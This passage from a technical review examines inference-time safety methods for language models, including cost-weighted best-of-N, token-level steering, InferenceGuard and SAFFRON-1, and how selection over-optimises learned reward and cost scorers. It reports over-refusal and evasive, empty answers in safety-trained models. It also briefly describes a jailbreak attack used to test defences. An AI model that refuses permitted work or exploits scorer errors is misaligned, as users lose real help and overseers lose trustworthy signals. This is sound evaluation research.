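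Searching over all distributions directly would be hopeless. LARA instead puts a price λ on cost and removes the constraint. For a fixed λ, the best distribution multiplies the reference model's probability of each answer by exp((reward − λ · cost)/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. The value of that solution depends only on λ:

g(λ) = β · E_x[log E_y exp((R(x, y) − λC(x, y))/β)] + λτ,

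where x is a prompt and y an answer from the reference model. Minimising g over λ ≥ 0 solves the original problem, as long as some distribution keeps the average cost strictly below the budget.

The slope of g at λ is τ minus the average cost under the best distribution for that λ. The slope never decreases as λ grows, because the second derivative of g is a variance divided by β. λ is too small if the average cost is over the budget τ, and larger than necessary if it is under, so bisection can find the right value.

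Chittepu and colleagues estimated g from 2,000 BeaverTails training prompts with 20 answers each. To guard against differences between these prompts and later ones, they resampled the calibration data 10,000 times and took the 97.5th percentile of the resulting λ values. The whole calculation took about two minutes, whereas fine-tuning a model takes hours.

They also prove a bound on the error in the estimated λ, but its conditions cannot hold in their own experiment. The bound includes an allowance for the error in estimating averages from a limited number of answers per prompt. Even with the most favourable constants, that allowance is too large unless there are more than about 530 answers per prompt, and they used 20. A smaller mismatch is that best-of-N returns the top-scoring candidate instead of sampling from the distribution in the theory. Whether the method keeps to its budget therefore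 has to be tested experimentally.

### What the sweep found

For the main sweep, Chittepu and colleagues used Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model they had fine-tuned on the Alpaca instruction data. They set a series of budgets, calibrated λ for each and measured the average cost of the answers that best-of-20 returned. The paper plots helpfulness without printing the values, but the inequality above implies that the reward lost between two rows is at least the fall in cost times the smaller λ and at most the fall in cost times the larger λ. The last column of the table gives these calculated limits, ignoring sampling noise.

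| Budget τ | Calibrated λ | Average cost | Reward lost since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.503 | – |
| −3.50 | 0.066 | −3.641 | 0.00 to 0.01 |
| −3.75 | 0.266 | −3.887 | 0.02 to 0.07 |
| −4.00 | 0.605 | −4.131 | 0.06 to 0.15 |
| −4.25 | 1.662 | −4.376 | 0.15 to 0.41 |
| −4.50 | 17.373 | −4.519 | 0.24 to 2.48 |

Early increases in λ lower the cost with little loss of reward. Raising λ from 0 to 0.605, the value for the budget that Chittepu and colleagues chose, lowers the average cost by 0.63 and the average reward by at most 0.22. Raising it from 0.605 to 17.373, an almost 29-fold increase, lowers the cost by only another 0.39 and the reward by at least 0.39 and possibly as much as 2.9.

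Both models were trained on comparisons, so we can convert these gaps into predicted human choices. If the gaps were the same on every prompt, annotators would pick the answer selected at 17.373 as less harmful about 60% of the time, and the answer selected at 0.605 as more helpful between 60% and 95% of the time. At best, the heavy weight gains about as much in harmlessness as it loses in helpfulness, and it could lose much more.

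A weight of 17.373 is also close to cost-only selection in practice. A budget of −5.00 could not be met, so even the lowest-cost answer out of 20 has an average cost above −5. Raising λ any further would lower the average cost by less than half a point.

The sweep shows that the calibrated λ is a little higher than necessary, although Chittepu and colleagues describe it as the boundary below which the system breaks its budget. With λ at 0, the average cost was already −3.503, which meets the budget of −3.50, yet calibration set λ to 0.066. For the budget of −4.00, linear interpolation between the neighbouring rows suggests that a λ of about 0.42 would have been enough, compared with the calibrated 0.605. Taking the 97.5th percentile probably explains much of the difference, and the unnecessary loss of reward is small.

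The budgets are harder to interpret. Chittepu and colleagues used −4 for Llama and 0.8 for Qwen2.5-3B, another small model, because the Llama reference model already had a low average cost. But they describe training the cost model only on comparisons. If they left out the safety labels that Safe RLHF uses to fix zero as the boundary between safe and unsafe answers, we couldn't tell from a cost of −4 or 0.8 whether an answer is safe. The difference between the budgets could then be partly an accident of training.

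The right weight, λ, also differs between models. Calibration gave about 0.6 for Llama and 2.0 for Qwen, and Chittepu and colleagues use 2.0 as their example of an excessive weight for Llama. A developer who copied λ from one model to another could easily end up on the flat part of the curve.

### Two judges, two answers

Chittepu and colleagues evaluated the Llama answers to 1,024 BeaverTails test prompts at λ = 0, 0.6 and 2.0. They scored the answers with the Beaver reward and cost models, two 7-billion-parameter models from the Safe RLHF project. They also had GPT-4o-mini, a small general model from OpenAI, rate each answer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness and separately for harmlessness.

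The Beaver evaluation supports the idea that there is a best weight. When λ was 0, answers were selected on reward alone and were highly harmful. The calibrated weight gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the methods that leave the language model unchanged. When λ was 2.0, helpfulness fell and harmlessness improved only marginally.

By contrast, GPT-4o-mini's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness changed little across the three weights. These ratings suggest that turning the cost model off had little effect on safety, and that more than tripling the calibrated weight had little effect on helpfulness.

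Chittepu and colleagues blame the judge, GPT-4o-mini. Across all their methods and weights, its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the Beaver scores. They conclude that both GPT-4o-mini ratings mostly measure general quality. Raising λ trades helpfulness for harmlessness, and a judge that doesn't separate the two would miss much of that tradeoff, so they recommend measuring it with the Beaver models.

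GPT-4o-mini's ratings are not necessarily more reliable than the Beaver models' scores. The Beaver models learned from annotators who judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, whereas GPT-4o-mini was only instructed to do so. Surface features such as apologies also influence model judges.

But merging cannot easily explain why the ratings stayed roughly level in both steps. A judge with a single quality rating would register no change only if the gain in harmlessness cancelled the loss in helpfulness. According to the Beaver models, harm fell a lot from 0 to 0.6, so a merged rating should have risen. From 0.6 to 2.0, they show helpfulness falling for little gain in harmlessness, so a merged rating should have dropped.

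GPT-4o-mini could also detect differences elsewhere in the same study. Its ranking of the methods broadly agreed with the Beaver models' ranking, and both put the Safe RLHF fine-tuned model first. Its harmlessness ratings also rose with λ for methods that apply the scores while generating the answer. If merging had hidden the effect of λ in best-of-N, it would probably have blurred the rise in these ratings too, unless that rise was much larger.

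The correlations are weaker evidence of confusion between the two scales than they seem. Some of the methods produced poor text, which a sensible judge might rate low on both scales. If so, pooling good and bad methods would produce a high correlation without any confusion. Even a correlation of 0.73 leaves nearly half of the variance in one rating unexplained by the other. The low correlation for the Beaver models does not show that they are accurate, because random errors would also lower it.

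The Beaver evaluators and the selecting models are separate models, but their agreement is also not fully independent evidence. The selecting models were trained on BeaverTails, which comes from the same research group as the Beaver models, so the two pairs may share some errors.

The alternative explanation is that the cost score had stopped tracking any harm a judge could notice. This fits the step from 0.6 to 2.0 well. In the sweep, going from 0.605 to 1.662 lowered the average cost by 0.25. With a gap of that size, annotators would be expected to agree with the cost model only 56% of the time, and a ten-point rating could hardly register the change. From 0 to 0.6, the cost fell by 0.63, which corresponds to an expected agreement of 65%, so it is more surprising that the rating did not change at all there.

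An average can also hide a rare but important improvement. Suppose raising λ replaced harmful answers rated 2 with harmless ones rated 9 on 3% of prompts and changed nothing else. The average would rise by only 0.21 points and look almost flat on a plot, even though a safety team would consider the change a success.

The heavier weight probably changed too few answers, or changed them too little, to move GPT-4o-mini's averages, and merging probably made the remaining differences harder to see. The results do not suggest that a heavier weight increased harm. The only evidence that helpfulness fell comes from learned reward scores, because GPT-4o-mini's ratings did not show a loss. Neither set of evaluators rated the Llama answers at 17.373, where the sweep suggests the trade-off is worst.

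Human comparisons could settle much of this with little effort. Many prompts probably have the same winning answer at λ = 0.6 and λ = 2.0, so reviewers could skip those. For the rest, they would read the two winning answers side by side and say which is more harmful and which is more helpful.

### Guiding answers by cost alone

Ji and colleagues provide a more extreme example because they included a baseline that ignores reward completely. The numbers here come from the appendix of their 2025 preprint, in the version that reports safety rates of 91.04% and 100% for their own method. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) published a later version in a journal as *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference Time*.

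The baseline is a variant of ARGS, a method that chooses each next token by combining the reference model's probabilities with a learned score. Ji and colleagues tested it using reward, reward and cost together (λ = 5), and cost alone. The reference models were Alpaca-7B, which has had no safety training, and Beaver-7B-v3, which has. In the last column, an answer counts as safe if its accumulated cost stays within a budget of 10.

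| Reference model | Score that guides the answer | Average reward | Average cost | Within budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | none | 6.15 | 1.33 | 29.5% |
| Alpaca-7B | reward | 6.74 | 1.47 | 28.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | reward and cost | 3.21 | −0.85 | 75.8% |
| Alpaca-7B | cost only | 0.19 | −2.21 | 81.6% |
| Beaver-7B-v3 | none | 5.83 | −2.89 | 75.9% |
| Beaver-7B-v3 | reward | 6.72 | −2.59 | 78.5% |
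| Beaver-7B-v3 | reward and cost | 2.26 | −1.64 | 81.0% |
| Beaver-7B-v3 | cost only | 0.01 | −3.27 | 98.4% |

Cost-only guidance nearly eliminated the reward on both models. Compared with unguided answers, the reward fell by almost four times the standard deviation of the unguided answers' rewards. Guiding by reward with the same method raised the reward slightly, so choosing tokens by a learned score does not by itself cause this loss.

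The printed examples are barely readable, so they are harmless in the sense that nobody could use them. When asked about the legal risks of selling counterfeit goods, the cost-only version of Beaver-7B-v3 began "There are unfortunately been a significant and steady rise worldwide" and broke off without answering.

The gain in safety is less certain than the loss of helpfulness, because the same cost model guided and evaluated the answers, and the table has no independent rating of harm. The table also probably overstates how much cost-only best-of-N would reduce helpfulness. Best-of-N returns a complete answer that the reference model wrote without guidance, so it would normally return a fluent refusal or a cautious reply where token-by-token guidance produces broken sentences.

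The same appendix includes results for weighted best-of-N with Alpaca-7B. At N = 500, doubling λ from 5 to 10 lowered the average reward from 6.04 to 5.51 and the average cost from −1.27 to −1.44. The share of answers within the budget rose from 52.2% to 54.0%. This looks like the flat part of the curve in the LARA sweep, although the numbers do not fit the weighted rule exactly. By the inequality above, lowering the average cost by 0.17 from its value at λ = 5 should lower the average reward by at least 0.85, but the reported drop is 0.53. Either the test sample was small or the published averages come from slightly different scores than the ones used for selection.

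Much of the reward lost at N = 200 was avoidable. With λ = 5, the selected answers had an average reward of 5.25, below the 6.15 of unselected answers, and 54.2% were within the budget. Ji and colleagues also tried a rule that penalises cost only when an answer exceeds the budget. Its answers had an average reward of 7.51, and 60.1% were within the budget. The weighted rule had a much lower average cost (−0.72 compared with 0.67), but this was partly because it favoured lower costs even among answers that were already acceptable.

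The loss of helpfulness also depends on the reference model. With the safety-trained Beaver-7B-v3, weighted best-of-N at N = 200 raised the average reward from 5.83 to 6.61 while lowering the cost. When most candidates are already safe, best-of-N can select more for helpfulness, even with a fairly heavy cost weight.

### Refusals, short answers and vague answers

A lower reward score shows that helpfulness was lost, but not what the user received instead. The model may have openly refused, given a short answer that stops before the useful part, or written several vague paragraphs that give the user nothing to act on.

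*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) uses a scheme that could separate some of these cases. GPT-4o-mini sorted replies to harmless requests into helpful compliance, unhelpful compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. The study counts both kinds of compliance as desirable, which makes sense for studying excessive refusal. In an experiment on the cost weight λ, grouping them would hide a shift from helpful to unhelpful compliance, which is one of the main losses to look for.

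Refusal rates alone can greatly understate the loss of helpfulness. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compares models with and without safety training in several languages. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, the loss closely tracked the increase in refusals. In other settings, explicit refusals accounted for little of the loss, so the answers must have become worse.

Some of these answers are sympathetic but empty. *EmoRSS* (2026), which tests a way to stop models from refusing harmless, emotionally worded requests, notes that a reply can acknowledge a person's feelings without addressing the request. With the intervention, substantive answers to 128 such requests rose from 98 to 112 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 110 to 119 for Qwen3-8B. Some of the replies that improved had not contained a refusal, so a count of refusals would have missed them. Harmful compliance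 stayed the same on average for Llama but rose from 0.52% to 2.08% for Qwen.

Short answers can also result from how the cost is computed. Ji and colleagues report that most of the safe ARGS answers were very short, which they attribute to the safety constraint. Their cost accumulates token by token, so an answer that stops early has fewer chances to go over the budget. A cost model that scores a complete answer once does not favour short answers by design, though it could learn to if short replies in its training data were mostly refusals. Reporting the length of the selected answers at each λ would reveal the problem, as long as someone also checks whether the short answers are sufficient, since a short answer such as "Call an ambulance" may be exactly right.

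Developers had already seen evasive answers in training. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) describes early models that answered almost any sensitive question with the same exaggerated replies, such as advice to seek professional help. The paper attributes this to optimising too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. A model can score well on harmful requests just by recognising and declining them, which is easier to learn than giving a useful answer.

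Later training experiments support this explanation. *SafeSearch* (2025) trained an agent that answers questions by searching, then tested it on 300 OR-Bench prompts. When trained with rewards for both safety and helpfulness, the agent refused fewer than 15%. A version trained without the helpfulness reward refused more than twice as often. Some refusals were reasonable responses to ambiguous requests, but the ambiguity was the same for both versions, so it is unlikely to explain the difference.

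But a model can be safe without being evasive. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compares a model trained to refuse with one trained to give as much help as it safely can. In a controlled experiment, their safety scores were similar (0.87 for the refusal-trained model and 0.90 for the other), but the safe-completion model was considerably more helpful. It also gave a third fewer clearly unsafe answers.

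Best-of-N can return a helpful and harmless answer only if the reference model writes one. A moderate λ can select careful, useful replies from a set that also contains harmful answers and refusals, but no value of λ will help if every candidate is either harmful or evasive.

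## Experiments with cost scores applied while the answer is written

Best-of-N can only return answers that the reference model writes in full. Steering the text as the model writes it relaxes this limit, because the system can steer away from a harmful continuation after a few words. But the cost model then has to score unfinished text, and its errors can affect one answer many times instead of once.

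### Steering one token at a time

At each step, the reference model gives every possible next token a probability. Token-level guidance adds a learned score S to the logarithm of that probability,

log π(token | text so far) + w · S(text so far + token),

and either samples from the adjusted distribution or takes the token with the highest total. S can be reward minus λ times cost, and w sets how strongly the score steers the text. Chittepu and colleagues used w = 2 and considered only the 50 likeliest tokens at each step. With w = 2, lowering a token's cost score by one point multiplies its odds against an otherwise equal token by e^(2λ), which is 3.3 at λ = 0.6 and 55 at λ = 2.0.

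Steering changes the probability of each token, and these changes multiply over the answer. If steering makes each of 30 successive tokens twice as likely as under the reference model, the whole passage becomes 2^30, or about a billion, times more likely. Best-of-N can make an answer at most N times more likely, so it would need at least a billion candidates to match this. Steering can therefore produce text that ordinary sampling practically never would, and the scorer's errors on such text start to matter. The barely readable answers from cost-only ARGS, described in the previous section, are probably text of this kind.

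### What the score of a fragment should predict

A cost model trained on complete answers isn't trained to score unfinished ones, so its training doesn't determine the scores it gives them. For example, an answer about pickpockets that has reached "One of them bumps into you while the other" could become a warning or a lesson in stealing. A cautious opening can also mislead the model, as in the reply that calls money laundering highly illegal and then explains how to do it.

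The right score depends on how the answer is likely to end. Suppose the aim is to multiply the probability of each complete answer by exp(w · S), then rescale. The fragment score that achieves this exactly is

V(fragment) = (1/w) · log E[exp(w · S(complete answer))],

where the average E runs over the reference model's ways of finishing the fragment. When V guides each token, the rescaling at each step cancels the score of the fragment before it. All the intermediate scores drop out, and each complete answer gets the weight that its final score calls for. Errors in the fragment scores do not generally cancel like this, so each token can add a new one.

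Calculating V would mean averaging over every possible ending, which Chittepu and colleagues point out is intractable. The three token-level methods they tested approximate it differently, and they describe the differences as follows:

- **ARGS** uses a scorer trained on complete answers and applies it to fragments unchanged.
- **PARGS** trains a scorer on fragments. Each fragment inherits the label of its complete answer, so if annotators preferred one answer to another, the scorer learns to prefer its opening too.
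- **CD-Q** trains a scorer to predict the score that the finished answer can be expected to get.

The inherited labels in PARGS can be wrong. An answer may lose a comparison because of its last sentence, and the scorer is then trained to rate its harmless first sentence as worse too. With enough data, these labels should average out to how often an opening leads to the losing answer. This average roughly predicts how an answer will turn out, but it is based on the endings in the training data, which may differ from those the reference model would write.

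CD-Q comes closest to V but is not the same. If a fragment has two equally likely endings with scores of 6 and −1, its expected score is 2.5. With w = 2, V is about 5.7, because later steering can still favour the better ending. An expected score therefore undervalues fragments that the system could still steer towards a good ending. *Efficient Inference-time Control and Alignment*, a thesis that proposes PARGS and a faster method called FaRMA, also concludes that stable guidance requires carefully designed token-level reward models.

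### Safer but less helpful answers

Chittepu and colleagues used the same combined score, reward minus λ times cost, for these methods as for best-of-20. On the Beaver scores for the Llama model, harmlessness rose for all three token-level methods, but their helpfulness fell below that of the fine-tuned reference model. CD-Q was the most harmless of the three, and its harmlessness rose with each increase in λ. Best-of-20 at the calibrated λ balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than any of them.

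GPT-4o-mini, which was not used for steering, also ranked CD-Q first among the token-level methods. It rated ARGS and PARGS poorly for helpfulness, although their harmlessness improved as λ grew. These ratings are the best evidence in the comparison that token-level steering reduced harm that an outside judge could detect. There was no sign of harm rising again, but λ took only three values, up to 2.0.

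The order of the methods fits the idea that a scorer should predict how an answer will end, but the methods differ in other ways too, so the comparison does not test that idea on its own. CD-Q had no public code, so Chittepu and colleagues wrote their own version, which scores every possible next token in one pass. They also used only one steering strength, w, and a smaller value might have preserved more helpfulness. Their calibration of λ assumes that the system chooses between complete answers, so it is only a reasonable starting point for token-level methods.

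The steering itself, rather than the weight on cost, probably causes part of the lost helpfulness. The paper reports poor helpfulness for all the token-level methods, with no exception for λ = 0, where they steer by reward alone and should be more helpful than the reference model. Ji and colleagues found that reward-only ARGS raised the average reward slightly, but they measured it with the same reward model used to choose the tokens. The Beaver evaluators were separate models. Over-optimising the fragment score would produce this contrast, although the two experiments also used different language models and settings.

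### A safety budget that runs down

Ji and colleagues developed InferenceGuard, which steers in blocks of 32 tokens and keeps a running safety budget. The budget starts at d = 10. If the text at step t adds a cost c, the remaining budget z changes by the rule

z(t + 1) = (z(t) − c) / γ.

The discount factor γ makes later costs count slightly less. It was 0.999 in their training set-up, so the rule is close to plain subtraction. Once the budget reaches zero, a large penalty replaces the reward for the answer.

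InferenceGuard can calculate the cost so far, but it also needs a prediction of how an unfinished answer will turn out. A second network, the *critic*, makes this prediction from the language model's internal activations. Ji and colleagues trained it on five answers per training prompt, sampled from the reference model. The critic learned to predict from partial answers whether the complete answer would stay within the budget and what reward it would get. Like CD-Q, InferenceGuard uses a learned prediction for partial answers instead of applying a score meant for complete ones.

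The search then repeats these steps until the answer is complete:

1. Sample 128 continuations, each one block long.
2. Give a continuation its predicted reward if the critic considers it more likely than not to end within the budget. Otherwise, give it the penalty.
3. Keep the best quarter and extend those.

If none of the continuations is acceptable, the system tries again, avoiding at each position the tokens that the failed continuations used there. After two rounds, it continues with what it has, even if every continuation is over budget.

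### What "almost surely safe" guarantees

In mathematics, "almost surely" means "with probability 1". The theorem assumes that an optimal policy for choosing tokens has a finite expected penalised cost even when the penalty for using up the budget is infinite. Any chance of using up the budget would make that expected cost infinite, so the policy stays within the budget with probability 1.

The proof is sound, but like the guarantee of Pandit and colleagues, it covers only the learned cost, not actual harm. The theorem also applies to an ideal policy, whereas InferenceGuard runs a limited search with a fallible critic. On Alpaca-7B, about 9% of InferenceGuard's answers exceeded the budget.

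Another difficulty is that Ji and colleagues assume costs are never negative, but the average costs in their results are mostly negative. Under their assumption, a budget cannot recover once the answer has used it up. With negative costs, a policy that always keeps some budget left would still meet the constraint. But unless the running total counts negative costs as zero, safe-looking text adds to the budget, so a long cautious opening could offset a harmful passage later.

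Two of the printed answers roughly follow this pattern. Both come from a beam search that ranked partial answers by reward and cost together, without a budget. One first denies that a cyberattack can manipulate market prices, then recommends spreading false information to cause panic. The other calls it harmful to make people feel bad about themselves, then lists ways to do it. These examples are hand-picked, so they do not show how common the problem is.

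### Safety rates of 91% and 100%

Ji and colleagues tested InferenceGuard on prompts from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. The safety rate is again the share of answers within the budget of 10. In the table below, best-of-N and beam search also use this budget and penalise answers that exceed it.

| Method | Alpaca-7B: safety rate | Alpaca-7B: reward | Beaver-7B-v3: safety rate | Beaver-7B-v3: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
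| No guidance | 29.47% | 6.15 | 75.89% | 5.83 |
| Best-of-200 | 60.07% | 7.51 | 97.76% | 9.01 |
| Beam search, N = 128 | 58.89% | 8.29 | 97.36% | 10.31 |
| InferenceGuard without critic | 88.14% | 7.08 | 99.7% | 10.26 |
| InferenceGuard with critic | 91.04% | 6.81 | 100% | 10.27 |

Most of the advantage over beam search on Alpaca-7B appears before the critic is added. Ji and colleagues explain that ordinary beam search does not account for its earlier mistakes, so the retry rule probably produces much of the 29-point gain. The critic adds about three points. On the safety-trained Beaver-7B-v3, the budget was easy to meet, and the search mostly increased the reward.

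The same cost model supplied the targets for training the critic, guided the search and calculated the safety rates. The rates therefore show only that the search found answers the cost model scored as safe, not whether actual harm fell. The reward scores have the same weakness, because one reward model also served in all three roles.

An accumulating cost also favours stopping early, and ARGS met the constraint this way, with mostly very short answers. Ji and colleagues found that adding the running budget to ARGS did not help, because the budget had no influence until it had run out. By then ARGS could not recover, since it commits to one token at a time.

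### Tree search against jailbreaks

Qiu and colleagues compared search methods as defences against an attack that makes the model continue a harmful answer, the same attack they used in their best-of-N experiment. Llama Guard 3 1B scored partial answers for beam search and for Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations before choosing one. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against each defence on two sets of harmful prompts. Each defence used the same amount of computation.

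| Defence | Ai2 Refusals | Harmful HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 89.7% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 43.5% | 79.4% |
| Beam search | 41.5% | 75.8% |
| Best-of-N | 28.5% | 58.2% |
| SAFFRON-1 | 17.5% | 40.9% |

Best-of-N beat both conventional search methods, but this does not show that the search methods exploited the scorer's errors. Qiu and colleagues attribute the result mainly to the computation that scoring requires. Best-of-N scores each answer once, whereas tree search has to score many fragments and so explores less text on the same budget. Exploring more did help in beam search, where expanding four branches instead of two lowered the attack success rate from 78.1% to 56.2%, but it took 2.6 times as much computation.

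SAFFRON-1, the paper's own method, reduces the computation needed by using a scorer that rates all possible next tokens at once. Llama Guard labelled the four million fragments used to train it. The scorer's ratings were usually within one point of Llama Guard's on a scale from −10 to 10. As the search widened from 1 to 64 partial answers, the success rate on HEx-PHI fell steadily from 82.7% to 33.6%.

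That fall would be strong evidence against over-optimisation if an independent judge had measured it. But the judge is unnamed and the continuations are at most 32 tokens long, as with the paper's best-of-N curve. The printed answers refuse, sometimes in odd terms. In one, the model calls itself a "professional ethics enthusiast", and in another it claims to be a human rights advocate. A search for the safest-scoring text may tend to find phrases like these.

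Qiu and colleagues also explain why their scorer is unreliable on tokens that never occur in its training data, such as words in other languages. They prove that training leaves one component of these tokens' scores, the bias term, at its initial value. A search for the highest safety score could therefore pick such a token because its score is arbitrarily high. SAFFRON-1 excludes these tokens, but this doesn't correct errors on tokens that do occur in the training data.

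### Interrupting the answer instead of steering it

A guard can also check the text as it is written and intervene only when something looks unsafe. *CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues) combines such a guard model with a rollback mechanism. Like a filter, this kind of guard does not reward extremely favourable scores, but missed harm can still accumulate over a long answer. As a hypothetical example, if each accepted block has an independent 2% chance of being unsafe, a four-block answer has about an 8% chance of containing an unsafe block.

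Frequent checks can also cause a defence to reject harmless content. Tan, Dong and colleagues report in *Calibrating Inference Time Alignment with Sequence-level Risk Accumulation* that earlier defences often do this, and propose accumulating risk over the whole sequence instead.

### Whether repeated steering exploits the scorer more

There is a good theoretical reason to suspect that InferenceGuard over-optimises the cost model more than best-of-128 does. InferenceGuard keeps a quarter of its partial answers after each block and extends each survivor about four times. With four blocks, the expected number of copies of a given answer among the last 128 candidates is at most 128 × 4³ = 8,192 times the answer's probability in a single draw. The search can therefore make that answer up to 8,192 times as likely, even without the retry rule. Best-of-128 generates about the same amount of text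 but can make an answer at most 128 times as likely.

The argument behind Huang and colleagues' bound for best-of-N implies that the largest possible average error grows with the square root of that factor, so the limit for the block search is eight times as high. This is a worst case, and the error may be well below it if the search's forecasts are accurate. The theorems on filter-then-rank do not apply here because they exclude adaptive search.

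The experiments also do not show whether repeated steering exploits a safety scorer more than independent sampling does, so this is still a conjecture. GPT-4o-mini rated the token-level methods' answers as more harmless as λ grew, which is evidence against the idea that stronger steering soon makes answers more harmful. The answers' poor helpfulness could arise because the methods exploit the scorer or because the scorer rates unfinished answers badly. InferenceGuard has no independent measure of harm, and the SAFFRON-1 comparison does not separate the quality of a search from the amount of computing it uses.

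A direct test would use the same reference model and cost model for both approaches and compare sets of answers with the same average cost score. Annotators would then rate the harm in each set without knowing which method had produced it. If the steered answers were more harmful at the same score, steering would have exploited the cost model more. Matching the two methods on computing time instead would show which one gives safer answers for the same amount of computing time.

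## Tests of remedies

Most remedies for over-optimisation come from work on reward models, and researchers have tested only some of them on harm. The remedies also act on different steps of the selection process, so one that removes one kind of error can leave another in place.

| Remedy | What it changes | What the tests measured |
|---|---|---|
| Soft best-of-N, Best-of-Poisson and HedgeTune | How strongly selection favours the best score | General quality, by a learned score |
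| InferenceTimePessimism | How far the returned answers may move from the reference model's | Correct answers, mostly in mathematics |
| Caution | The scores of unfamiliar answers | Correct answers in mathematics and reasoning |
| Constrained pessimistic sampling | How strongly the reward ranking favours any accepted answer | Harm, by a model judge |
| Excess-cost penalty | Which costs count against an answer | Harm, by human reviewers |
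| A scorer that can reject every candidate | When the system may return nothing | The tone of film reviews |

### Softer selection

Soft best-of-N draws N candidates and picks one at random, favouring those with better scores. When the score is a cost, the probability of picking candidate *i* is proportional to exp(−k · C_i), where C_i is the candidate's cost. At k = 0 every candidate is equally likely, and at very large k the method almost always picks the one with the lowest cost.

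In the pickpocket example, the refusal has a cost of −6, the full harmless answer −3 and the harmful answer 5. With k = 1, the system returns the refusal 95% of the time. With k = 0.2, it returns the refusal 60% of the time, the full answer 33% and the harmful answer 7%. Softer selection makes the full, useful answer more likely, but it also makes the harmful answer more likely, even though the cost model had scored that answer correctly.

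Khalaf and colleagues studied soft best-of-N and their own method, Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of candidates (one plus a Poisson variable with mean μ) and returns the one with the highest proxy score. They show that Best-of-Poisson comes very close to the highest average proxy score possible at a given Kullback–Leibler divergence. At the same average score, its divergence is at most 0.007 above the minimum possible.

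However, that optimum applies only to the proxy, which may differ from what it is meant to measure. Best-of-Poisson multiplies the probability of the top-scoring answers by up to μ + 1, as ordinary best-of-N does with μ + 1 candidates. Its advantage is convenience, because the optimisation pressure is set by a single number, μ, which can take any value. It protects against over-optimisation only if μ is chosen well.

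HedgeTune, from the same paper, makes this choice. It needs a set of answers with both a proxy score and a true score, from people or from a better but more expensive model. It converts the proxy scores to ranks and looks for the setting at which the average true score stops improving. For best-of-N in cost terms, with h(u) again the average harm at rank u, the condition is

∫₀¹ h(u) · (1 + N log u) · u^(N−1) du = 0,

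which sets the slope of average harm to zero. For soft selection, the condition is that harm and rank have zero covariance among the returned answers. At that point, pushing further towards the best-scoring answers no longer reduces harm.

Khalaf and colleagues first tested these methods on 60,000 answers to one summarisation prompt. They set the proxy equal to the true reward except among the top-scoring answers, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true reward. With only the top 5% reversed, well-tuned soft selection gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N once N reached about 50.

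A more realistic test used small proxy models trained on preferences generated by a larger "gold" reward model, with 25% label noise in some runs. Each proxy scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Like the earlier test, this one did not measure harm. Where over-optimisation appeared, tuned soft selection reached the peak gold score without the later decline. Where a proxy always disagreed with the gold model, the best setting was k = 0, which means not using the proxy.

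Softening also has a limit. In the earlier example, where the cost model misreads 1% of answers, all of them fully harmful, the best choice of N reduces average harm from 0.51 to about 0.19. Any rule that favours lower-cost answers, however gently, is equivalent to mixing random picks from the best-scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and so on. The best such rule picks at random from the top 14% and gives an average harm of 0.14. A cost model that ranked every answer correctly would achieve a lower average with only seven candidates. Reducing harm below 0.14 requires new information about which low scores are wrong.

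### Choosing N from labelled answers

HedgeTune searches for a point of zero slope, relying on the theorem that the average true reward has at most one turning point. The example with two turning points showed that this theorem is too broad, so the search can stop at the wrong place. A developer can instead use the same labelled answers to estimate average harm at every N and look at the whole curve.

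A greater difficulty is that labels on random answers provide little information about harm at large N, because few of those answers have extreme ranks. The usual formula for the effective size of a weighted sample gives M(2N − 1)/N² for M labelled answers. With M = 1,000, the labels are worth about 121 labels on answers returned by selection when estimating harm at N = 16, and about eight at N = 256. Labelling low-cost answers more often, and correcting for this in the weights, would give a much more precise estimate for the same effort.

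Choosing the N with the lowest measured harm also repeats the original problem on a small scale. Suppose the true rate of harmful answers is 10% at all nine values of N a developer tries, and reviewers label 300 separate returned answers for each. The lowest measured rate will be around 7.5% on average, so the chosen N will look better than it is. Using the same prompts for every N makes the comparison less noisy, but the developer still needs new prompts to measure harm at the chosen N. A sensible tie-breaker is the smallest N whose result is not clearly worse than the best, since it takes less compute and gives the cost model's errors less influence.

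### Limiting how far selection can move

InferenceTimePessimism, the more cautious algorithm from Huang and colleagues, limits selection with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence. This is the average, over the returned answers, of how many times more likely selection has made each answer, minus one. The Kullback–Leibler divergence averages the logarithm of that number instead, so it is much less sensitive to a few very large increases.

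For example, suppose selection raises the chance of one badly misjudged answer from one in a million to one in a hundred. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is then only about 0.08, but the χ² divergence is about 100. This closes the loophole that Kwa and colleagues used to get arbitrarily high rewards at a tiny Kullback–Leibler divergence. If ε is the cost model's root-mean-square error over the reference model's answers, its average error over the returned answers is at most

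ε · √(1 + χ²).

If ε is 0.05 and the χ² divergence is at most 3, the average error is at most 0.1, however many candidates the system draws.

The algorithm uses rejection sampling to seek a high learned reward minus a penalty on the χ² divergence. It draws candidates and accepts each with a probability that depends on its score. Huang and colleagues prove that, with the right penalty, the regret is as low as any method can guarantee, and that drawing more samples does not make it worse. The answers can still be harmful, because the lower bound on regret for any method is ¼ · √(C · ε²), where C measures how well the reference model covers good answers. If C is 50 and ε is 0.05, every method has some case in which its answers are about 0.09 more harmful than the ideal, on a scale from 0 to 1.

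In their GSM8K test, accuracy and the learned reward both levelled off under InferenceTimePessimism, whereas accuracy fell under best-of-N. The developer still has to choose the strength of the penalty, so tuning the penalty replaces tuning N. A poor choice probably matters less here, because drawing too many candidates no longer lowers accuracy. But as Sriraman and Block noted, best-of-N with a well-chosen N usually did as well or needed fewer samples. All of these tests scored answers for correctness rather than harm.

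### Penalising unfamiliar answers

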